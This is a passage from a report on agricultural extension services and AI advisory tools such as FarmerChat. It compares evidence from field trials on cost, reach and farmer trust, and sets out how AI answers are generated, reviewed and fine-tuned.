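Elsewhere farmers seldom took up the offer of help. Only 13% of the Kenyan farmers who could request a call did so, and under 1% of farmers in other programmes rang a free hotline. In Uganda about 9% of the households invited to use the recorded phone line called from the number researchers had on file, though others may have used a different phone. The Gujarat farmers, by contrast, had agreed to take part, owned phones and received regular reminders. They also owned roughly six acres each, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton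 Farmers in Gujarat*, so they were not the smallest farmers. If an AI service refers farmers to a person but leaves them to make the call, most won't, including some who have received wrong advice.

Local detail made little difference to purchases either. In two of the Kenyan programmes, some farmers received texts about soil acidity in their area while others received general advice. Farmers who received the detailed texts learned more about lime in one programme, but they were not significantly more likely to buy it in either.

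Checking and adapting advice may still be useful despite these results. The field officers repeated a message the programme had already approved, so they had no errors to catch, and both versions of the soil text recommended the same product. By contrast, a reviewer who replaces a herbicide that would kill a farmer's sesame changes what the farmer sprays. The trials suggest that having a friendly person repeat correct advice adds little, so an AI service that pays for human time should spend it on finding and correcting mistakes.

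### Why estimates of the return vary so much

Published estimates of the return to extension range from nothing to many times the cost. One reason is that officers don't choose farmers at random. A simple comparison of farmers who see an officer with farmers who don't measures two things at once:

observed difference = effect of the advice + difference that would have existed anyway

Comparing visited and unvisited farmers can overstate the gain from extension visits if officers favour farmers with better land and more money for fertiliser. Suppose visited farmers harvest 2 tonnes of maize per hectare and unvisited ones 1.6 tonnes, but the visited farmers would have harvested 1.9 tonnes without any advice. The visits then add 0.1 tonnes per hectare rather than the apparent 0.4, and the return on their cost is a quarter of what it seemed.

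The choice of places can also bias results. A government may open its first extension offices in fertile districts with good roads, where harvests would have risen faster anyway. Waddington and colleagues found that the weaker field-school studies systematically reported larger effects. Three-quarters of the evaluations made no serious attempt to allow for differences between participants and other farmers. Waddington and White report in a summary that most field-school projects targeted better-off farmers, so such differences are likely.

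It can also be hard to separate the effect of advice from that of the supplies that come with it. An extension agent in Ethiopia may bring improved seed and fertiliser and advice on using them. Abate and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the gains in yield more likely came from the supplies than from the advice. Crediting the whole gain to extension would greatly overstate what an adviser, human or AI, could achieve through advice alone.

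Farmers' answers can mislead too. Across four of the text-message programmes, the effect on lime use looked larger in surveys than in purchase records. In one programme, some farmers who had not redeemed their lime coupon said they had used lime. Of those who named a shop, 17% named one that had no lime in stock at the time, compared with 9% of other lime users. Some had probably given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

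Estimates can also change as researchers rework their data. In an early draft of *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2016) reported that the Gujarat phone service raised cumin yields by 28%, and cotton yields by 8.6% among farmers who received reminders. They estimated a return of $10 for each dollar spent. By 2020 they no longer found systematic evidence of higher yields or profits. Researchers still cite the early result. Van Campenhout and colleagues, for example, cite the 2016 draft as evidence of significant gains in both crops.

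A very cheap service can have a high return even when each farmer gains little. Fabregas and colleagues calculate that three texts about lime bring an average benefit of about 25 cents per farmer. That is a return of $8 for every dollar spent if each message costs one cent, and $83 if it costs a tenth of a cent. Both returns exclude the cost of designing and managing the programme, and rely on separate field trials for the effect of lime on yield.

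Some of these researchers have ties to the services they study. Cole co-founded a nonprofit that provides phone advice to farmers, Kremer sits on its board, and Digital Green helped fund the Ethiopian trial. The researchers still reported modest gains in yield or none, which is a reason to take those results seriously.

### How many officers there are and whom they reach

Published staffing ratios for the same country can differ several times over. Tracing them to their origins explains some of the disagreement.

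| Country | Farmers per officer | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 1,150 | Pethe, from an article by ECHO India |
| India | More than 750 | Collis and colleagues, from Nandi and Swamikannu (2019) |
| Kenya | About 5,000 | Pethe, from a paper on the benefits of investing in extension |
| Kenya | More than 1,000 | Collis and colleagues, from a Kenyan government document of 2012 |
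| Ethiopia | About 230 | Abate and colleagues, from Berhane and colleagues (2018) |

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower figures for India and Kenya. These are limits, not estimates, so they don't strictly contradict Pethe's. But a reader who sees only "1 to 1,000" for Kenya would think an officer there had a fifth as many farmers as Pethe reports.

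The ratio of farmers to agents also depends on who counts as a farmer. Pethe estimates that India has about 200,000 active public agents, who would serve 230 million people at 1,150 farmers each. That is close to Cole and Fernando's count of 250 million people working in agriculture, so the ratio seems to count individual workers. Several workers may live on the same farm, in which case each agent would serve far fewer households. For Kenya, Pethe's 3,000 to 5,000 officers would serve 15 to 25 million people, which also seems too many to be a count of farms.

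Sources disagree on how many farmers per extension officer the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommends. Pethe gives 750 when discussing India and 400 when discussing Kenya, while Davis and colleagues give 500. India and Kenya both have more farmers per officer than any of these figures.

An officer's other duties reduce the time available further. Ethiopian agents spend only about 35–50% of their working time on training and advice, according to Abate and colleagues. An officer who works 1,800 hours a year and spends 40% of them on advice would have about three hours a year for each of 230 farmers, 38 minutes for each of 1,150, or less than nine minutes for each of 5,000. Travel would take up some of that time.

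In India, 5.7% of farmers said they had received information on modern farming methods from a public extension agent, according to 2003 data from the 59th round of the National Sample Survey, cited by Cole and Fernando. Pethe, citing a 2024 article in *Frontiers in Sustainable Food Systems*, gives a figure of 10% of farm households. He also reports that 42.2% of farm households received technical advice from some source in the main season of 2019, but that figure includes advice from input dealers and other farmers, so it is a poor measure of public extension's reach. In Uganda, Van Campenhout and colleagues report that 20% of households in a 2013–14 national survey had received extension in the past year.

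Extension officers are much more likely to reach some farmers than others. Pethe reports that government officers in India are 22 times as likely to reach large farmers as those with less than a hectare. If that is a ratio of probabilities, officers would reach only about 4.5% of the smallest farmers even if they reached every large one. Women and farmers in dry or remote areas are also less likely to receive advice.

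The Ethiopian trial shows the gap between men and women in the same household. In villages without the videos, 43–50% of household heads, nearly all of them men, had received an agent's advice on their main crops, compared with 19–26% of their spouses. When agents invited both spouses to the videos, more wives received advice on wheat and maize and their test scores rose slightly, but the household was no more likely to adopt the practices.

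Officers who review AI answers from a desk might reach some people whom field visits miss. But they would be unable to look at the crop, and women without their own phones might still have to ask through a husband.

### What officers and dealers gain from their advice

Extension agents often have to contact a set number of farmers. Cole and Fernando note that monthly quotas lead agents to choose the farmers who are easiest to reach and to stop once they have met the quota. Local politicians may also steer agents towards their supporters. Farmers rarely have a say in judging the service, as Davis and colleagues point out, so an agent can be rated well while giving poor advice. A quota for reviewing AI answers would similarly tempt reviewers to approve everything, because that would be the easiest way to meet it.

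Paying for results can work better, depending on which results are rewarded. One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells inputs to farmers, offered its Kenyan field officers 50 cents for each farmer who adopted lime. Fabregas and colleagues report that the share of farmers buying lime rose by 13 percentage points, far more than with text messages. But lime helps only on acid soil and is a waste of money elsewhere, and officers received the bonus for the sale whether or not the harvest improved.

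Input dealers face this conflict. They are often nearby, know what is in stock, and give free advice, but they earn money only if the farmer buys something. Cole and a colleague tested the advice at 36 dealerships near the Gujarat study area. Dealers rarely matched their recommendations to the farmer's pest problem, and they often suggested older pesticides that no longer worked against the main cotton pests. Ignorance may explain some of this, but a dealer with old stock to sell has little reason to learn that it no longer works.

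Public employment doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because some extension workers also sell pesticides. Waddington and colleagues mention workers who sold them while promoting field schools that aimed to reduce spraying. In Gujarat, farmers with access to the phone service relied less on dealers for pesticide advice. The agronomists who answered their calls worked for a nonprofit and earned no commission.

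This suggests that an AI service can rely on a dealer to say which of two approved products is in stock, but that someone who doesn't profit from the sale should decide whether the farmer needs to spray.

### Cost per farmer

Cost comparisons are easy to get wrong because some figures are per farmer contacted and others are per farmer who changes a practice. The Ethiopian figures below are the programme's total cost divided by the number of farmers it targeted.

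| Method | Cost per farmer contacted or targeted | Cost per extra farmer who adopts a practice |
|---|---|---|
| Field days, Kenya (Fabregas and colleagues) | $9 | $38–46 for lime |
| Bonus for field officers, Kenya (Fabregas and colleagues) | 50 cents per adopter, plus training | $1.88 for lime |
| Group video, Ethiopia, as tested (Abate and colleagues) | About $3.80 | $16–30 |
| Group video, Ethiopia, at full coverage (Abate and colleagues) | About 80 cents | $3–6 |
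| Home video, Uganda (Van Campenhout and colleagues) | $5.54, excluding fixed costs | Not calculated |
| Phone advice, India (Cole and Fernando) | $7 for nine months | Not calculated |
| Three text messages (Fabregas and colleagues) | 0.3–3 cents | About $1.50 for lime at the higher price |

Text messages are by far the cheapest way to contact a farmer, but their advantage shrinks when cost is measured per farmer who changes a practice. At the higher message price, the texts cost only slightly less per adopter than the bonus for field officers. The field days also covered subjects other than lime, so the figure for them assigns only a fifth of their cost to lime, which favors field days in the comparison.

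The Ethiopian figures exclude the agents' salaries, because the video was an addition to an existing service. A country without those agents would have to hire them first. The figures for full coverage are projections that assume the videos would work as well with nearly six times as many farmers. Pethe puts Digital Green's video method at about $3.50 per farmer per changed practice, compared with $35 for ordinary extension. The $3.50 figure is close to the Ethiopian projection but well below the figure from the trial itself. The tenfold saving matches the result of a small 2007 trial in India, so it may not apply to a national service.

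In Uganda, the largest running cost was the person who carried the tablet from house to house. Van Campenhout and colleagues estimate that the programme would have to reach about 10,000 households to break even. Using less qualified staff and showing the video once would cut the running cost to about $2.36 per farmer. Those savings might be reasonable when the worker only has to play a video, but a service that needs someone to spot a dangerous herbicide can't save money in the same way.

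The Gujarat phone service is the closest of these to a human check on each answer, since agronomists dealt with every question themselves. Farmers were willing to pay about $2 for nine months of the service, less than a third of what it cost to run. A similar service with almost 600,000 farmers in the Indian state of Odisha costs about $2 per farmer a year, so serving more farmers could close much of the gap between cost and what farmers will pay. But sending a recorded message to more farmers costs almost nothing, whereas every additional question takes up an agronomist's time. AI drafts could reduce that time if the agronomist can check a draft faster than she could answer the question.

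## Whom farmers believe: experiments in Malawi and elsewhere

Correct advice improves a harvest only if the farmer acts on it. An officer who checks AI advice might therefore help even when the draft needs no correction, because farmers may follow advice from an officer that they would ignore from a chatbot. Researchers have studied whose advice farmers follow ever since hybrid corn spread across Iowa.

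### Hybrid corn in Iowa

Hybrid corn left the experimental stage around 1927, and almost every Iowa farmer was planting it a little over ten years later, according to Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*. In 1942 the state's Agricultural Experiment Station funded a study of how this had happened. The sociologist Bryce Ryan designed the survey, and his assistant, Neal Gross, set out to interview 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

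Ryan and Gross reported in 1943 that farmers had first heard of the seed from salesmen, and that their neighbours had done most to persuade them to try it. Some farmers were recalling decisions more than ten years old, so their memories may be unreliable. The pattern is still plausible, because a salesman profits from the sale and farmers can see in a neighbour's field how the seed does on similar soil. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, an Iowa extension report, describes salesmen as important in making farmers aware of new commercial products, although more people learn of new ideas from the mass media.

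Everett Rogers built on this work in his 1962 book *The Diffusion of Innovations*, according to Living History Farm's *Diffusion of Information*. He grouped people by how early they adopt a new technology, beginning with the "innovators" who try it first. Many extension programmes follow a similar logic, training a few early adopters and expecting everyone else to copy them.

### Officers, lead farmers and peers in Malawi

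Malawi's agriculture ministry had begun to use this approach by 2009, when more than half of its extension posts were vacant. Officers picked one "lead farmer" per village, usually someone literate, with more land and a record of trying new methods. *Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014) compared this model with one that used a group of five "peer farmers", whom the village regarded as ordinary.

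The experiment covered 168 villages. An officer spread the message alone in 25, a lead farmer in 50 and peer farmers in 45, while 48 comparison villages received no message, according to J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*. Every village chose its lead and peer farmers in the same way, whether or not they were then trained, so the researchers could compare trained messengers with farmers chosen for the same role but not trained.

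In four dry districts the messengers taught pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. In four wetter districts they taught "Chinese composting", a way of turning crop residues into compost after the harvest.

Half of the messengers of each type could also earn a reward. In the first year, they earned it if villagers' average score on a test about the technique rose by 20 percentage points, and in the second, if adoption rose by 20 points. The reward was a bicycle for officers, a bag of fertiliser for lead farmers and a package of legume seeds for each peer farmer, worth about $80 in total per village for each type.

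Peer farmers who were not rewarded learned little about the technique themselves. Rewarded peer farmers scored about twice as high as untrained peers, and 81% of them held at least one training session or demonstration, compared with 39% of unrewarded peers. The rewarded farmers' neighbours scored 12 points higher on the test than farmers in the comparison villages, who averaged 9%.

The table shows how many percentage points higher adoption was than in the comparison villages when messengers could earn a reward. The figures in J-PAL's summary differ from those in the 2014 paper, probably because the researchers revised their analysis before publishing *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019).

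| Messenger | Pit planting, 2014 paper | Pit planting, J-PAL | Composting, 2014 paper | Composting, J-PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 5.5 | No increase | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| Lead farmer | 6.3 | 7 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Five peer farmers | 10.2 | 14 | 26.1 | 39.1 |

Peer farmers rank first in every column, but the order of officers and lead farmers changes between versions, so it is unclear from the data which of those two is more persuasive.

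The 2014 paper also estimates that rewarding peer farmers in the pit-planting districts raised maize yields across the village by 18%, or by 11% after adjusting for earlier yields. Only about one household in ten took up the technique because of the reward, so even the lower figure implies that adopters more than doubled their yields. That is possible, since earlier trials found gains of 50–100%, but the estimate is imprecise. Farmers in these villages also used more herbicide and planted more beans among their maize, which may explain part of the gain. Composting produced no clear increase in yield.

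The programme cost about $17 per household, including the research. That is $167 for each household that adopted pit planting and $65 for each that adopted composting.

### Why similarity and rewards mattered

Villagers rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and more skilled than peer farmers and talked to them more often, but lead farmers were not the most persuasive. More villagers considered the average peer's farm similar in size to their own (43%, compared with 34% for the lead farmer). Peers who were rewarded persuaded more people where their farms were no larger than their neighbours'. Having more relatives in the village did not make them more persuasive.

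BenYishay and Mobarak explain this with a model of what a farmer learns from someone else's experience. Let *σ*² be the farmer's initial uncertainty about how to use the technique profitably, *ρ* the precision of the messenger's explanation, and *D* the difference between their farms. After hearing the message, the farmer's uncertainty is

1 ÷ (1/*σ*² + *ρ*²/*D*²)

If all three values are 1, the explanation cuts the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5. If the messenger's farm is twice as different, the same explanation cuts it only to 0.8. That messenger would have to be twice as precise to be equally convincing, which takes more work.

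Rewards matter because the messenger does the work while the neighbours get the benefit. The model predicts that rewards will most affect messengers who resemble many of their neighbours, because these messengers can reach the adoption target with less effort.

Rewards also led more peers to use the technique on their own land. Neighbours were more likely to adopt it where peers used it themselves, but a lead farmer's own use was not reliably linked to adoption. Villagers rated peers who were rewarded for persuading them as more honest and knowledgeable than unrewarded peers.

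One weakness of the design is that it compares five peers with one lead farmer. BenYishay and Mobarak therefore compared larger peer-farmer villages with smaller lead-farmer villages, where the number of messengers per household was similar. Adoption was still 23 percentage points higher with rewarded peers.

An officer who approves AI answers at a desk doesn't have a farm like the farmers' own, or a plot where they can see the advice in use. For a new technique, officers might persuade more farmers by first giving the approved advice to a few ordinary farmers to try.

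### When one contact is not enough

Farmers may also want to hear about a new technique from more than one person. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues tested this in 200 Malawian villages, again with pit planting, in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021). Officers trained two farmers in each village, and only the method of choosing them varied.

In simple contagion, a farmer learns enough to adopt from one informed contact. In complex contagion, the farmer needs at least two. Beaman and colleagues give an example with eight farmers in two groups. In the first group, farmers 1, 2 and 3 all know one another. In the second, farmer 6 knows 4, 5, 7 and 8, farmers 4 and 5 know each other, and so do 7 and 8. The only link between the groups is that farmer 3 knows farmer 5.

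| Informed contacts needed | Farmers trained | First round | Second round | Others reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 and 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 | Nobody left | All six |
| Two | 1 and 6 | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Two | 5 and 8 | 6 | 4 and 7 | Three of six |

Training farmers 1 and 6 reaches everyone if farmers need only one informed contact, but reaches nobody else if they need two, because no farmer knows both 1 and 6. If farmers need two, training farmers 5 and 8 instead reaches farmer 6, who knows both, and then farmers 4 and 7, who each know farmer 6 and one of the trained farmers. The spread stops there because farmer 3 knows only one informed person. Under the two-contact rule, 40% of the possible pairs reach nobody else, and no pair reaches more than three others.

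To apply this in real villages, the researchers asked more than 80% of households whom they consulted about farming. They then used simulations to choose the best pair for complex contagion in 50 villages and for simple contagion in another 50. The complex contagion pairs were usually two well-connected farmers, while the simple contagion pairs were one well-connected farmer and one on the edge of the network. In 50 more villages they chose the pair using only the location of people's homes, and in the last 50 the officers chose as they normally would.

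By the third year, someone other than the trained farmers had adopted pit planting in 85% of the villages with two well-connected farmers, compared with 73% under both the simple-contagion and location methods and 54% where officers chose the farmers to train. These figures come from a sample of households in each village, so they miss some adopters. The share of farmers who adopted was much lower, at about 11% with two well-connected farmers and 7.5% with the officers' choices. That difference could be due to chance.

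Some evidence suggests that farmers need two trained contacts. After a year, farmers who knew two trained farmers were 6 percentage points more likely to know how to plant in pits than those who knew none, while those who knew one were less than 2 points more likely. In the second year, farmers with two contacts were 4 points more likely to adopt pit planting than those with none, and farmers with one contact were 1 point more likely, but the gap between two contacts and one was not statistically significant. That gap had disappeared by the third year.

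If farmers do need two contacts, an officer's approval of an AI answer may not be enough to spread an unfamiliar practice. The chatbot and the officer are hardly two independent sources, because the officer is endorsing the chatbot's answer and may never have tried the practice. This matters less for urgent decisions, such as how to deal with caterpillars in maize, because the farmer can't wait two seasons to see what her neighbours do.

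### Better-trained messengers in Mozambique

Extension services could also try to improve what the messengers know. Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017), in *Seeing is believing?*, studied this in Mozambique, where extension relied on contact farmers to pass on advice, as Training and Visit had done. All the villages had contact farmers and the same extension network, but the researchers added direct training for the contact farmers in some of them.

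*Seeing is Believing? Evidence from a Demonstration Plot Experiment in Mozambique*, a summary of preliminary results on the website of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes the training of contact farmers in sustainable land management. The contact farmers also kept demonstration plots. Overall, the training and plots had little effect on what other villagers knew or did. But where the programme included a female contact farmer, women adopted 10% more of the techniques, and both men and women said they had learned from her. An AI tool that only makes contact farmers better informed could have equally little effect on their neighbours.

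Farmers may learn more from officials even if they copy their peers. Ngoma, Mulungu and colleagues (2024), in *Does trust in the extension source improve learning outcomes?*, randomly assigned farmers in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe to training by a public officer, a private agent or another farmer. They measured trust with a standard game in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. Farmers trusted the public officers most, especially in Zimbabwe. Training raised test scores by 7 points on average, and by 9 when a public officer gave it. BenYishay and Mobarak likewise found that officers without a reward raised villagers' test scores by 18–20 points, more than any other messenger, but raised adoption of pit planting by only about 2 points.

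### The same advice from an AI system or a person

No published experiment appears to have given farmers identical advice attributed to an AI system, an officer and a neighbour. The closest is *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), a survey experiment with 250 German arable farmers. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice even when an algorithm performs better.

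In autumn 2024 the researchers offered each farmer hypothetical advice on spraying wheat with fungicide, from a human adviser or an AI tool. Both required the same data and took the same time. The researchers also told farmers that each source's past recommendations had improved on the farmer's usual practice 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. Farmers used a slider to show how much they would pay for each, and repeated the choice three times with different success rates.

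Most of the farmers were anxious about AI, as measured by a 16-statement questionnaire. The more anxious they were, the less they would pay for the AI tool relative to the adviser at the same success rate. A later analysis of the survey concluded that, for most farmers, the tool would have to outperform the adviser by 11–30% to seem equally valuable. That is nearly impossible against a good adviser, since even a perfect tool would do only 11% better than an adviser who is right 90% of the time. Much of the range is extrapolated, because the largest gap farmers saw was between success rates of 95% and 85%.

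Nobody in this experiment paid for advice or sprayed a field. The farmers also chose between an AI tool and an adviser, but a smallholder's alternative to a chatbot may be no advice.

Other studies disagree on how much the label matters. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports an experiment that separated who wrote a piece of health information from who readers thought had written it. The average trust scores were:

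| Actual author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| AI | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted text more when it was labelled as human-written (by 0.11–0.14 points) and when an AI had actually written it (by 0.22–0.25 points). An AI draft that goes out under an officer's name has both advantages, whether or not it is correct. However, in a preregistered online experiment on economic questions, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no sign that participants systematically favoured answers labelled as human.

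How a chatbot presents itself can also change whether people spot its mistakes. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed four WhatsApp chatbots with identical health content to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. One chatbot was neutral, one described what most other health workers do, one told stories about individual colleagues, and one spoke formally for the health department.

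The workers liked the chatbot that used stories best, but they often trusted it even when it was wrong. They liked the official version least, yet it made them more likely to pause, check and reject bad advice. The difference was larger when official guidance clashed with local circumstances, which is when a worker's own judgement is most useful. The workers were responding to test scenarios, not treating patients, but the result suggests that a friendly, familiar voice can make people worse at checking advice.

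Direct evidence from African farmers is limited. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) surveyed 36 Ghanaian farmers, and respondents said they trusted an AI draft more when they knew an officer had verified it. A survey can't show, however, whether they would have acted differently without the officer.

Better evidence may come from a trial in 317 Ethiopian villages, registered by Abate (2026) as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. In one group of villages, officers learn to use an AI adviser called FarmerChat. In a second group, they also encourage farmers to use it. A third group receives neither the training nor the encouragement. Comparing the first two groups should show what the officers' encouragement adds. A trial in 240 Nigerian villages, described in the AEA RCT Registry entry *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*,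 will measure trust in AI advice. But all its farmers have access to the tool, so it can't show how they would respond to a human adviser instead.

### A trusted messenger can spread wrong advice

None of these measures of trust or adoption shows that the advice was good. In Malawi, rewarded peers persuaded more farmers to make compost than to plant in pits, though only pit planting clearly raised yields. The peers' reward, like the lime bonus for Kenyan field officers, depended on adoption, not on the harvest.

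An officer's endorsement creates the same risk for AI advice. Suppose 1,000 farmers each receive an answer, 100 of the answers are wrong, and one farmer in five follows the advice. Then 20 farmers act on a wrong answer. If an officer's endorsement doubles the share who follow the advice but the officer corrects nothing, 40 farmers act on a wrong answer. The officer would have to catch half of the errors to bring the number back to 20.

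More generally, if endorsement multiplies the share of farmers who follow advice by *k*, the officer must catch at least this share of the errors to avoid increasing the number who act on wrong advice:

1 − 1/*k*

If an officer's name triples the share of farmers who follow the advice, the officer would have to catch two-thirds of the wrong answers to keep the number of farmers following wrong advice from rising. If mistakes do little harm, the endorsement may still be worthwhile when the officer catches fewer, because many more farmers also follow the correct answers.

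## FarmerChat: from a tool for extension workers to an app for farmers

FarmerChat is an AI assistant that answers farming questions sent by text, voice or photograph, usually within seconds and without an officer reading the answer first. Digital Green, which developed the videos in the Ethiopian trial, at first relied on extension workers to spread it and now offers it directly to farmers. The people who check its advice mostly do so by choosing the documents it draws on and correcting samples of its answers.

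### From village videos to a chatbot

Digital Green has used technology to spread farmers' knowledge since 2008, according to its *Cultivating the Future*. It says it has helped more than 104,000 government extension agents run video screenings and supported the production of over 10,000 videos in 40 languages. Each video needed one person to film it for a particular area and another to show it. ISDM's *Ask, and they receive* quotes a staff member who says Digital Green's earlier systems were very expensive to expand and left little room for features that farmers wanted.

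The chatbot opened in Kenya in October 2023 on the messaging service Telegram. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) divides the Kenyan users into government extension agents, lead farmers who each support 15 to 30 others, young rural entrepreneurs, and ordinary farmers. Telegram is less common than WhatsApp, but this mattered little while Digital Green was training agents and lead farmers, since trainers could help them install it. The chatbot later moved to an Android app. Collis and colleagues explain that rural users found it easier to tap on pictures than to type or record a question.

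By mid-2025, few users were coming to FarmerChat through the extension service. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a survey of 450 Kenyan users, only 7% had first heard of the app from an extension agent. Another 26% had first heard of it from friends or family, 24% through social media and 23% at FarmerChat training sessions.

### How many people use it

Published user figures are inconsistent. Digital Green's *FarmerChat* page gives 830,000 users, while more recent accounts give a million or more. Devex's *AI for agriculture*, reporting on a February 2026 summit, counts downloads, and the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds the work, counts installs. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* quotes Digital Green's communications director as saying that over a million farmers "use" the app. As with MahaVISTAAR's downloads, none of these figures shows how many people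 use the app regularly.

Dividing the number of questions by the number of users gives a rough test of each claim.

| Source | Users | Questions | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024 | Over 15,000 | Over 300,000 | About 20 |
| Davis and colleagues, April 2024–March 2025 | 165,000 | 200 million | About 1,200 |
| Digital Green's product page | Over 830,000 | Over 5 million | About 6 |
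| Rockefeller Foundation | Over 1 million installs | Over 10 million | About 10 |

Davis and colleagues report 200 million questions, which can't be right. Each farmer would have had to ask more than three questions a day for a year, and the later total is only 10 million. The true figure may be 2 million, or about 12 questions per farmer, which would also fit the collection of 2.2 million farmer questions that Collis and colleagues describe.

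*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1.5 million questions and cites the 2024 paper for it, but that paper reports 300,000. Even that figure seems to be rounded up, since the 2024 paper's figures for individual countries add up to about 275,500. The 1.5 million is plausible as a later count.

### One spoken question, step by step

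FarmerChat was one of five services in the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), which ran in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation funded AIEP with a two-year, $4 million grant. The platform was meant for women and for farmers with little literacy or digital skill, according to Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global's *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (2025). The five services use different software but share a basic design, which Collis and colleagues illustrate with a call from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya.

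The rains are late, and she asks in Swahili when to plant. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into Swahili text, and a translation model turns that into English. The system identifies that the question is about beans and requires weather data, then requests a forecast from an outside provider. A language model uses the question, the forecast, and passages on planting beans in Kenya from a collection of approved documents to write an answer in English. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili, and speech software reads it aloud.

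In this example the farmer waits five to eight seconds. In practice, all five services struggled to answer spoken questions consistently within five seconds. One cut its average to just under ten seconds by using computers in the same country and sending smaller audio files. That was a 25-fold improvement, so callers had previously waited about four minutes.

Each step can also introduce a mistake that the next one treats as fact. In Hindi, some speakers pronounce "mushroom" in a way that the software wrote down as the word for mosquitoes, so the system searched for advice on the wrong subject. Some translation models misread one spelling of the Hindi word for paddy rice as a word for money. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *q* and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is

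*q*ⁿ

With five steps that are each right 95% of the time, only about 77% of questions would get through without a mistake.

Less common languages have further problems. Digital Green and its partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers to build speech recognition for Gikuyu, a major Kenyan language. The system transcribed speech well, but the results were much worse after translation. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, and the translation models gave different meanings depending on which accent marks the transcript used.

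A farmer who asks about mushrooms and gets an answer about mosquitoes will notice the mistake. She is much less likely to notice if the software confuses two pesticides with similar names or mishears the age of her crop. An officer who speaks her language could catch such errors by reading the transcript alongside the answer, without knowing much about the crop.

### What the approved documents cover

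Most of the AIEP services drew on dozens of sources, and some on more than 100, including manuals from research institutes and government agencies. Even when material was freely available, qualified staff had to read it and remove outdated or irrelevant advice. FarmerChat's documents on Kenyan dairy farming include training manuals and a table of banned agricultural products.

FarmerChat's vetted collection of documents has gaps. In the 2024 study, the system answered about 75% of questions, a figure that includes any wrong answers and so doesn't measure accuracy. Two-thirds of the unanswered questions, or roughly one in six of all questions, were about farming subjects that FarmerChat was supposed to cover but lacked information on. The rest were about unsupported crops or had nothing to do with farming. Digital Green can use the unanswered farming questions to see which documents to add.

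Experts also write model answers, which developers use to test the system. By April 2025 Digital Green had 5,000 reviewed question-and-answer pairs for Bihar. The AIEP team separately worked with agronomists on 114 pairs, using common questions from the services' users and from the agronomists themselves. When several language models answered these questions, agronomists rated the answers very highly, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between models.

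The agronomists had trouble writing useful questions with only one right answer. The right amount of fertiliser, for example, depends on what grew in the field before, how much the farmer has already applied, and what she can afford. An answer can therefore score well on a test made of such questions and still be wrong for the farmer who receives it.

### Training a model on facts that experts have checked

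Digital Green has also tried putting expert knowledge into the model itself through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues grouped farmers' questions by similarity and prioritised the 20% of question types that accounted for 70% of all questions. Four specialists with 5 to 10 years of experience then corrected AI answers, adding details such as planting dates for Bihar and locally approved pesticides.

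Two reviewers independently scored a fifth of the answers. They agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on matters such as timing or the choice between organic and chemical methods. The team excluded any answer that recommended a banned pesticide or left out required safety instructions. They then split 11,966 corrected answers into about 110,000 "golden facts", such as a single urea dose and its date.

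In the resulting system, a fine-tuned model lists the relevant facts, and a second model turns them into a friendly reply with safety advice. The researchers measured how well the lists matched the experts' facts:

recall = expert facts that the model included ÷ all expert facts for that question

precision = facts in the model's answer that match an expert fact ÷ all facts in the answer

The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,197 questions that the researchers kept out of the training data. The larger training sets add AI-generated examples to the expert-reviewed ones.

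| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| About 12,000 expert-reviewed examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| About 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| About 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |

An expert answer contains about nine facts on average. Fine-tuning on the expert-reviewed examples raised the number the model included from between two and three to between four and five. The answers also contained more material that matched no expert fact. Some of this material may be true, since the experts didn't write down everything worth knowing, so a precision of 53% doesn't mean 47% of the advice was false.

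Singh, Ganesh and colleagues accept the loss of precision because leaving out a dose or a safety warning is riskier than adding something slightly inaccurate. That is reasonable for a question about when to irrigate, but for pesticides precision matters at least as much. Wu lost his sesame in Chuzhou because the plan included a herbicide it should have left out. The largest training set improved both measures, which suggests that developers don't have to give up one for the other.

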